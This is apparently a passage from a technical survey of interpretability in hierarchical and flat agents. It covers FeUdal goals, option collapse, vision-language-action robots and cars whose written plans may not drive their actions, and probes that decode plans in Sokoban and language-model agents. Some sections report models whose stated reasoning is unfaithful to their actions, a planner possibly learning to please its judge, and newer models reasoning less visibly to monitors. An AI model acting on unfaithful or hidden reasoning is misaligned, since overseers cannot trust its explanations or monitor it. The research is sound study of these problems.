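A FuN goal is a direction, so the agent can't reach it and the goal-achievement rate doesn't apply. A reader could instead calculate the average cosine between each goal and the change in the manager's features over the next ten steps. This average would be near 1 if the agent moved in the goal directions.

FuN's training doesn't guarantee a high average, because the worker maximises a weighted sum:

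task return + α × return for following goals

Vezhnevets and colleagues sampled α, the weight on the worker's reward for following goals, between 0 and 1. Agents with a high α tended to score better in two Atari games, Gravitar and Amidar, but the best value could be lower in other games. They also trained a worker only on the reward for following goals. It did better than the other simplified versions of FuN but worse than the full one. Designers who choose α by score may therefore end up with a worker that is rewarded less for following its goals, and they can't tell this from the score.

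There is some evidence that FuN's goals affect the worker. In the submarine game Seaquest, Vezhnevets and colleagues took single goals from the manager's output, held each one constant for a whole episode and recorded where the submarine went. It stayed in different parts of the screen under different goals, and surfaced for air under one of them. This was a real intervention because the researchers controlled the goal. However, they show results for only a few goals, and a change in behaviour doesn't show that the submarine moved in the direction the goal specified.

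The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge in "FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" is weaker. In this game, the player climbs ladders and collects keys. For each goal, the paper reports a search of the later part of the run for the state that best matched the goal's direction. The matches clustered at useful places such as the ladder and the key. That suggests the manager's goals were sensible, but it doesn't show that the worker followed them, because the search returns a best match even for a goal the worker ignored.

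Learned directions may also be harder to train with. When Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO a learned goal space like FuN's, its success in the ant maze fell from 99% to zero. They used their own version of FuN's components because the official code was not available. They think goals in the original state variables work better because the worker can start learning to reach them before the manager has learned anything useful. In their tasks, the more readable goals were also more effective.

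### Options that don't differ

Readers can interpret a log that identifies options only by number if each number stands for a distinct behaviour. Training often fails to produce such options. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) lists several forms of this failure, known as option collapse. Several options can become nearly identical, or, as mentioned earlier, one option can dominate or the agent can switch constantly between options.

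*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studied how this happens in the option-critic, which trains its options on the task reward alone. The main test was a small grid of four rooms with a target in one doorway. Earlier work had found that agents with more options reach the target faster, which seemed to show that the options were useful skills. Liu and Jing trained agents with one to eight options, then repeated the training with every option forced to stop after one step. In a third set of agents, options also stopped after one step, but the agents sometimes tried random actions during training. The table gives the average number of steps to the target, with runs cut off at 1,000.

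| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to stop after each step | Forced to stop, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

The first two columns are almost the same, so the benefit of extra options can't come from behaviour that lasts several steps. Extra options helped because they compensated for a fault in how each option learned. In many grid cells, an option settled on the first action that looked good and never tried another. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 60% of cells, however many options the agent had. But the chance that all of them were stuck in the same cell fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. The extra options gave the agent more attempts at learning the same policy, and an agent that explored properly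 needed only one option.

When this agent's log shows "option 3" followed by "option 5", the agent may have switched only because option 5 had a usable action in that cell. Someone reading the log would naturally look for two purposes, such as leaving the room and then approaching the target, but there may be none. Watching option 3 run wouldn't reveal a purpose either, since it would make progress in some cells and push against walls in others.

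Liu and Jing's clearest results come from agents trained with the option-critic method on this one small grid. A worker that earns a different reward for each goal has more incentive to behave differently under each one.

Designers can also directly reward options for differing from each other. Kamat and Precup add a bonus when two options assign different probabilities to the same actions, and they encourage options to stop where they differ most. In simulated movement tasks, the ordinary option-critic came to rely on one of its two options, while their agent kept using both. With the bonus, the options' index numbers refer to different behaviours, but a person still has to work out what each behaviour is for.

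Checking for collapse is much easier than interpreting the options. A researcher can take a few hundred states from the log, run every option in each one and compare the actions. If two options produce the same action in 98% of those states, a reader learns almost nothing when the agent switches between them.

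## Robots that state their next step in words

Many current robots put their next step into a sentence before they move, whereas an option's index number gives no clue to its purpose. These robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks trained first on images and text and then to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A robot arm might write "pick up the plate" and then reach for it. A driving model might write "slow down for the pedestrian", or select a named manoeuvre such as "lane change left", and then produce a path for the next few seconds. Many VLA models write free text, unlike the Minecraft agent of Shu and colleagues, which had a fixed list of phrases.

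### A sentence in place of a goal

If o is what the robot observes, z is the text it writes and a is the action, the model has this form:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The text serves as the goal. Summing the right-hand side over every possible text gives the same sum as for a manager and a worker. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) expresses robot policies this way and compares the model that writes instructions to the upper policy in the options framework.

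Most of these robots learn by imitation rather than from reward. Stanford's slides *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* describe the usual method. People divide recorded demonstrations into segments and label each one with a phrase. The upper policy learns to predict the phrase, and the lower policy learns to reproduce the matching movements. The labels tie each phrase to a behaviour, so the two levels cannot change what it means. The slides warn against training both levels together with a latent goal, because the result is "a flat policy".

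Some systems split the two levels between separate models, while others combine them in one. Hi Robot and the system in *τ0-VLA* (2026) pass written steps to a separate lower policy. According to *Physical AI*, π0.5 uses one model for both levels, while Gemini Robotics 1.5 mixes reasoning and actions in one model and has another for planning. The driving models Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA and the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA also write their reasoning inside the model that acts. *Physical AI* cautions that reasoning within a single policy doesn't necessarily create a hierarchical interface. For example, the part of Alpamayo that draws the path reads camera features as well as the network's internal record of the text.

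A person can easily replace a written step. Stanford's slides describe a robot that accepts spoken corrections, such as a reminder not to pour outside the bag. The lower policy then follows the correction instead of the upper policy's phrase.

### When the motion misses the plan

A robot can write a sensible plan and then take actions whose physical outcome doesn't match it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap in *Do What You Say*. In one example, the robot plans to pick up the soup but grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, a model trained on their smallest dataset wrote correct plans 100% of the time, and most failures came from the movements.

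Their remedy, called SEAL, checks movements before the robot makes them:

1. The model writes its next step and then proposes ten sequences of actions for it.
2. Copies of the simulator run each sequence to predict the result.
3. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the written step and answers yes or no.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

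SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the camera angle and background lowered its success rate to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next-best method. These results depend on a simulator that predicts outcomes very accurately. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would affect the check. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly when the view of the gripper is blocked.

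Wu and colleagues define the gap by outcomes, whereas faithfulness concerns the process behind an action. If the plan is to lift the soup, a robot that follows the plan but drops the soup has a gap, while one whose plan had no effect on its movements has none if it lifts the soup anyway. SEAL does give the plan some control, because its software selects movements by comparing them with the plan. A different plan could therefore lead to a different selection even if the text had no effect on the network's proposals. But if all ten proposals end with the cream cheese, the check can't produce one that ends with the soup.

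### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Suppose a car changes lanes and its text gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the text is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the scene. Text could improve driving without being faithful, for instance because learning to write it taught the network useful things about roads.

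The researchers first examined whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They ran two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 driving samples. For each sample, an annotator compared the two versions' texts and judged whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

Reinforcement learning often improved the path when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new reasoning, but it also improved when neither text fitted the scene and when the older text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair because the evidence is one person's judgements spread over six categories. The result also doesn't prove that the text has no effect.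 A worker can get better at carrying out the same goal, so if training mainly improved the worker, we would expect a better path even when the text didn't change.

### Overwriting a step

A stricter test changes the text and observes the path. Foutter and colleagues describe a faithful policy as a chain:

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → path

Each stage depends only on the one before it. If someone overwrites the manoeuvre with "turn right", the path must therefore satisfy

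p(path | do(manoeuvre = turn right), scene, earlier text) = p(path | turn right)

The term "do" means that a person sets the manoeuvre, whatever the model would have written. The equation requires that the scene influence the path only through the manoeuvre. If a person changes the manoeuvre from staying in the lane to turning right, the car must turn right, whatever the camera image shows. Overwriting an earlier stage, such as the justification, should change the manoeuvre and then the path.

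Taken literally, this condition is too strong for a usable car. The planner has fewer than a hundred combinations of speed and steering labels, but a path has 24 points over six seconds. A policy that received only "turn right" would have no information about how sharply the road bends. A more realistic requirement would be that the label determines the manoeuvre and the policy takes the details from the scene. Foutter and colleagues did not run the overwriting test, which they judged generally impractical to train on directly. They looked instead for something they could measure in ordinary output.

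They check consistency instead. A run is consistent only if all five of these pairs agree: scene and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. They then prove that, with a perfect judge of agreement, a policy that satisfies the chain always produces consistent runs. Each stage comes from the one before it, so neighbouring stages agree, and stages further apart agree because they are connected only through the stages between them. One inconsistent run is therefore enough to show that a policy isn't faithful in this sense.

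The proof assumes that each stage follows from the last in the ordinary meaning of the words. A policy that always turned left after writing "turn right" would satisfy the equation, because its path would depend only on the label, but a judge would mark every run as inconsistent. This is the renaming problem again, which the chain alone doesn't rule out.

Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either. A car could have one network that draws a path from the camera image and another that describes the same image in words. If both learned from good drivers, the text would read "stop for the red light" whenever the car stopped for one. All five pairs would agree, yet deleting the second network would leave the driving unchanged. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency filters out some unfaithful text but doesn't certify the computation behind the rest.

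### Training for consistency with Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to turn consistency into a reward. This vision-language model estimates the probability that each pair agrees. They trained it on 40,000 driving records, some of which contained deliberate errors, such as a justification borrowed from another scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the records, and on a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on new records was 87%, and it was weakest at judging whether a justification followed from the description.

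The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a driving planner from the same starting point. Pinocchio's version earned this reward, along with a term for correct formatting:

reward = −path error + Σ log c(u, v)

Here c(u, v) is the critic's probability that stages u and v agree, and the sum covers the five pairs. A very unlikely pair brings a large penalty, so four good matches can't easily make up for one contradiction. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training in the United States.

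| Training after imitation | Average path error | Fully consistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Path accuracy plus similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy plus Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's headline gains in faithfulness, 4% and 18%, are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two above it. They measure consistency, which the paper uses as a stand-in for faithfulness. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. The planner's path error was about 4% higher than when it was rewarded for path accuracy alone. It also described scenes less accurately than the planner that learned from expert reasoning, and its advantage over that planner came from paths that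 fitted the words better.

In the second row, rewarding only the path raised consistency by almost 16 points, which complicates the idea that task reward does not keep the text in line with the actions. Most of the gain came from paths that matched the text better, while the share of accurate scene descriptions rose only from 48% to 52%.

Foutter and colleagues also tested the planner on 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to include a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. They counted how often both the text and the path responded properly to the hazard. The rate was 7.6% for Pinocchio's planner and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a reported 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

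Scored separately, the Pinocchio planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its text in only 18.2%. In at least nine scenes, then, the path responded to a hazard that the text did not properly take into account. Even after the planner was trained for consistency, information from the camera was affecting its path without appearing in its text.

### What happened when researchers changed the words

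Other groups have run overwriting tests on driving models. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator. ORION's text matched its changes in speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Alpamayo's text matched much less reliably, so a reader of the logs would have trusted ORION more.

The interventions gave the opposite result. The researchers took text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a run on an empty road, which shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the repeated word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore changed ORION's path regardless of what it meant. With Alpamayo, text about a car ahead made the vehicle cover 20 metres less in about six seconds, while text that called for acceleration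 lengthened the planned path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a similar split with real driving data. They compared each change in the text's meaning with a harmless paraphrase, and measured the effects relative to that of blanking out the cameras. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes, but deleting its text affected the path more than reversing the decision in it. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern, with changes of meaning moving its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text had hardly more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo apparently got enough from the cameras to plan its usual path, but misleading text could still change it.

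Alpamayo's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. This probably overstates the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on, and a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. The 14% to 19% figure is also hard to interpret, because a car that faithfully follows an instruction to move over slightly should change its path much less than a car that can't see.

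| Model | Do the words match the action? | Does their meaning change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | usually | little or not at all |
| AutoVLA | usually | somewhat, but less than removing the text |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | often not | yes, by an amount that depends on the scene |

It is uncertain how strongly Alpamayo responds to its reasoning text. Nguyen and colleagues tested it in a simulator unlike its training data, which probably made it rely more on text, and they treat their figures as upper limits. In a single scene from *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory reasoning did not change Alpamayo's path.

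When text controls a car, false text can make it drive dangerously. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo text saying that the road was clear, it hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had stopped every time with its own reasoning. Even with the false text, it stopped for a car blocking the lane. A faithful record therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and designers who strengthen the link between words and actions also need a way to catch wrong words.

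In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a partly written text would turn out wrong, and to steer the model towards better wording. Correct reasoning in Alpamayo rose from 76% to 90%. Changing only the text reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult clips, but the reduction over the full set of 888 clips was not statistically significant.

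With the same method, DeepThinkVLA correctly stated whether the arm was holding something 90% of the time, up from 69%, but its task success stayed at about 78%. Before the correction, the gripper moved as stated after 9.0% of intentions to grasp or release, moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and barely moved after the rest. In some of the cases where it barely moved, the arm may have still been on its way to the object, so the opposite movements are clearer evidence of a mismatch between the robot's words and actions. In a further test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be chance.

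### Ways around the words

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning when the words carry information the robot lacks. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. When the instruction named the wrong objects, the robot succeeded in 11.5% of episodes. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning the robot would have written for the correct one, it succeeded in 59.3%.

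The two results are consistent if the robot relies on its written reasoning mainly when it has no other source for the same information. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the action part of the network still received the correct instruction and the camera images. It could determine the action from these without the written step, so correcting that step changed little. This is an example of the condition that a goal must drive the action, and it shows that whether the goal does so can differ between situations for the same robot.

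Designers can close some of these routes. The lower policy in *τ0-VLA* receives the current subtask in place of the overall instruction, so it has to rely on the subtask's wording whenever the scene allows several tasks. The lower policy in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) receives both, which gives it another way to work out what to do. A worker that received only the goal, with no observations, would have to rely on the goal entirely. But it could not detect obstacles, so the manager would have to include every turn in the goal, which would make the log faithful but very long.

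Designers seeking better performance may choose models whose explanations have no influence on their behaviour. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect text, and its score for navigation decisions fell from 72% to 12%. They then trained models to choose the action first and write the explanation afterwards. These models performed better in both driving and robot manipulation, but their explanations, though readable, can't have caused the actions because they were written afterwards.

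ORION and AutoVLA show that goals and actions can agree across many logs even when the meaning of the goals has little effect on the actions. Agents that choose goals by reinforcement learning, such as HIRO, could have the same fault because their workers also see the full state, so their logs need the same overwriting test.

The comparison is weaker on how likely the lower level is to ignore its instructions. A lower policy trained by imitation learns to reproduce recorded movements, so if the scene already predicts those movements, the policy can ignore the words without doing worse in training. HIRO's worker loses reward if it ignores the goal when the manager sends it somewhere unexpected. FuN's worker is closer to the robots because it also earns the task reward. Direct evidence on large robots may take time, since Stanford's slides still list fine-tuning such hierarchies with reinforcement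 learning as an open research problem.

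## Experiments that read plans inside flat agents

A flat agent doesn't output goals that can be logged, but its network may still compute something like a plan before each action. Researchers have started to find, read and change these plans. Their work matters here because the case for hierarchical agents depends partly on the assumption that flat agents are opaque.

Many earlier attempts to explain flat agents used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an agent's action. In a driving game, the map might light up around the car ahead. A viewer would probably conclude that the agent is braking to avoid that car, but the agent could also be using the car to tell where the lane runs. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) argues that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent, but that these still have to be tested. *Interpreting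 Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as a reason to avoid saliency maps, because interpreting them can be subjective.

*Interpretable by Design* (2025) objects more broadly that methods applied after training try to extract information from networks that nobody designed to be inspected. This makes the work harder, but Bush and colleagues showed that it can succeed.

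### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to look ahead. Bush and colleagues used an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets.

Their agent is flat. It uses a network design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent trained on 250 million steps of play without an explicit model of the game or any intermediate goals. Its network carries a memory from one step to the next in three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates the layers three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a "tick".

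DRC agents were already known to behave as if they plan. For instance, they solve more puzzles when they get extra computing time before the first move. But a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the memory itself. They guessed that it would consist of two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction
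- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The right answer depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers ran it for 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards. They then trained probes on these labels. A probe has one vector w of 32 numbers for each value. It multiplies a square's memory, g, by each vector and picks the value with the highest score:

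score for value k = wₖ · g

The probe has only 160 numbers to learn (five vectors of 32), so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. It also reads the memory of just one square, so if its answer reflects a wall on the far side of the board, the network must already have brought that information to the square.

Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1, which gives the five values equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect probe scores 1. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the board itself instead of the agent's memory. Averaging their results for the five values gives these scores, with ranges covering the three layers:

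| What the probe predicts | From the agent's memory | From the board |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will step | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Where boxes will be pushed | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |

This baseline is easy to beat because one square of the board contains almost no information about the rest. When both kinds of probe could read a three-by-three patch of squares, the baseline rose to 0.46 for steps and 0.52 for pushes. The probes on the agent's memory still scored far higher, with at least 0.88 for steps and 0.94 for pushes.

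### Watching the plan change

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often several grow at once. In one puzzle, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side of the box it needed to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route. In other puzzles, the arrows changed which box would go to which target.

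Unlike HIRO's goal log, the Sokoban probes show a route that the network dropped, but they don't show why. The researchers attribute the change to a blocked corridor, and they designed these puzzles by hand to make plans easy to see.

Bush and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on chosen examples. They made the agent wait five steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and the decoded plans became more accurate over those ticks. They also examined the agent at many points in training and found that it began to benefit from extra computing time in the same period that the probes became accurate.

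The decoded plans often contain mistakes, more about the agent's own steps than about the boxes. Most of these mistakes disappear later in the episode, but until then, the plans decoded from the three layers can differ. A reader also has to go through 1,152 labels per move, because there are two facts about each of 64 squares, in three layers and at three ticks. Most of the labels are "never", but a goal log is still much shorter.

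### Steering the agent through its plan

An accurate probe shows that the memory contains information about future moves, but the agent might not use it. To find out, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally takes the short route. They then edited the memory by adding the probes' own vectors:

new g = g + wₖ

The researchers added the "never" vector on squares along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. Each edit always raises the probe's score for value k, by wₖ · wₖ, so a higher score doesn't show that the edit changed the agent's behaviour. An edit therefore counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

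The researchers redirected the agent's own walk in one set of puzzles and the path of a box in another. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's walk, probe vectors | Agent's walk, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
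| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to the next. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can steer the agent away from it. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but the gap between 80.6% and 4.1% in the third layer is hard to explain unless the agent uses the plan. The researchers made the 200 puzzles in each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

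These edits are like replacing a manager's goal in a hierarchical agent, and they are stronger causal evidence than Hafner and colleagues offered for Director's decoded goals. But Sokoban is a favourable case, because a plan in this game is easy to describe in advance and the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for facts about each square. They also found similar signs of planning in a network of another type and, in preliminary tests, in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

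### From probes to the network's weights

Probes show what information a network contains, but not how the network computed it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, using another Sokoban agent of the DRC design. The agent has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. One, for example, is active on squares from which a box will later move right. Anyone who knows what each one represents can read these "path channels" without a probe.

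To check the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still lowered the share by 41.3%.

They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing the channels or adding probe vectors. Each test covers a single move, so the results aren't comparable with Bush and colleagues' rates for whole puzzles.

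| What the researchers edited | Path channels | Probe vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that tend to be active at the same time as the plan. That conclusion seems too strong for box movements, where the difference between the two methods is too small to be sure of, given the margins of error. For the agent's own movements, the difference is large, and a probe that predicts well may still be a poor guide to which part of the network matters.

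Once they knew what the channels meant, the researchers could interpret the weights between them. Some weights start short stretches of path next to boxes and targets. Others extend a path one square at a time, going straight unless a turn is necessary. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

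This mechanism explains why the agent takes one route and not another, which a goal log usually can't do. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent route length, although an observer might assume they do because the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. Short routes usually win because they link a box to a target in fewer ticks and are established first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. On ordinary boards, an agent that compared lengths would behave in much the same way, so logs of states and actions would rarely show which method an agent used.

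The researchers could also predict the effect of changing the weights. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised longer paths and let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other separately trained networks. However, 21 channels in this small network still have no clear meaning.

### Giving the work to AI agents

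Reading a flat agent this way takes a lot of skilled work, but AI may reduce that work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The team worked in Station, a simulated research community where agents choose their own experiments and read one another's papers. The team started with six agents running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none had internet access.

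Du and Chung divided the main results of Bush and colleagues into 11 findings. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. It did better at finding concepts with probes than at steering the agent or explaining how plans develop, and it missed that plans grow from both ends. The original paper may have been in some of the models' training data, which would inflate the result.

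Other AI research systems recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings. Judging by their records, they seem to have chosen unsuitable concepts to probe for at the start, which spoiled the later experiments. Bush and colleagues' own results also depended on a good guess about what a plan would look like.

### Maps and plans in a language model

Researchers have started to apply similar methods to agents based on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one move at a time.

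The researchers trained probes to identify what was in each square of the maze from the network's activity just before the reasoning began. In 11 by 11 mazes, a linear probe correctly identified about 39% of squares, and a small neural-network probe about 76%. The neural-network probe's map was blurry and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. But its best guess for the goal was, on average, less than two squares from the real one, even in the largest mazes.

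These maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map. The model could have chosen those moves using an inaccurate internal map of the maze. But probes also make errors, and with only four possible moves, a faulty decoded map will sometimes make a wrong move look right by chance. About 87% of all moves were right for the real maze and 82.5% for the decoded map, so the probe probably misses some of the information the model uses to choose moves.

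Arghal and colleagues then trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. The results depended on when they read the network:

| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The first move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the first five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning |

Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a path through a maze often continues in a straight line. Still, the pattern suggests that reasoning shifts the network's activity from the wider route towards the next move. The decoded maps also became less accurate after reasoning, with the share of correct squares falling from 75% to 60%. Someone who probes the network at only one moment could therefore miss a plan that was readable earlier.

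The evidence that the model uses these maps is weak. The researchers took activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied it into the network. Copying a single layer at the points they had probed had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they copied all the layers together, either where the network reads the maze or just before it outputs a move. Copying at the first point is nearly the same as changing the maze, and copying at the second is nearly the same as changing the move directly.

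### Values that are represented but not used

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three language models (GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and found many cases where a probe showed that the model rated one action as best, but the agent took another. In one test, the agent had to cross a 5 by 5 grid while seeing only the squares next to it. In the other, it had to find and buy a suitable product in a simulated online shop. The agents often went back and forth between the same actions, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 81% of its grid episodes.

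For each possible move in the grid, the researchers calculated a value:

value of a move = −(shortest distance to the goal after the move)

They measured the distance on the part of the map the agent had seen and treated unseen squares as free. In the shop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 sampled continuations. They then trained linear probes on the network's activity to rank the actions by value.

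In the grid, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states. When the smaller Qwen model made a mistake in the grid, the probe had the right answer more than 99% of the time. In the shop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of states, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%.

The probes could be assembling these values from separate facts about the map, without the network ever computing them. The probes rank moves correctly when an obstacle forces a detour, so they don't simply measure the distance to the goal. That makes this explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

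Luo and colleagues tried to steer the models by adding the probe's direction to the network's activity, much as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban. This had small and inconsistent effects. A method they call Natural Value Transport worked better. It compares the network's activity in pairs of situations with different values, such as the same grid with one square marked as blocked or free. From many pairs, it learns a matrix B that links the two changes:

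change in activity ≈ B × change in value

Adding B times the desired change in value shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. When a probe selected the move to encourage and this method made the edit, the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30% over 100 test maps. The larger Qwen model's average reward in the shop rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The other improvements were smaller, and one of them, a rise from 58% to 64% over 100 maps in the grid, could be due to chance.

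The best direction for detecting a value may therefore not be the best one for changing the agent's behavior. Treating the probe's output as the agent's reasons would often be a mistake, and so would trusting the text that the driving model ORION writes.

### Where the wider effort stands

Sokoban agents are tiny compared with current language models, and the largest research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks in as much detail as Taufeeque and colleagues achieved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious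 reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

One of Lindsey's reasons applies to any agent that explains itself in words. As models become more capable, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it more urgent to monitor internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate that activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

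*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends probing to driving policies, looking for both the car's own plan and its predictions about the vehicles around it.

### Flat agents that learn from subgoals

Designers can also use subgoals to train an agent that never outputs any. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, developed a method called SAW (Subgoal Advantage-Weighted Policy Bootstrapping), which learns from recorded behaviour in three stages:

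1. Learn V(s, g), which estimates how close state s is to the final target g.
2. Train a helper policy to reach states that lie only a short way ahead.
3. Train the final policy to act, when given the distant target g, as the helper would act when given a nearby subgoal w.

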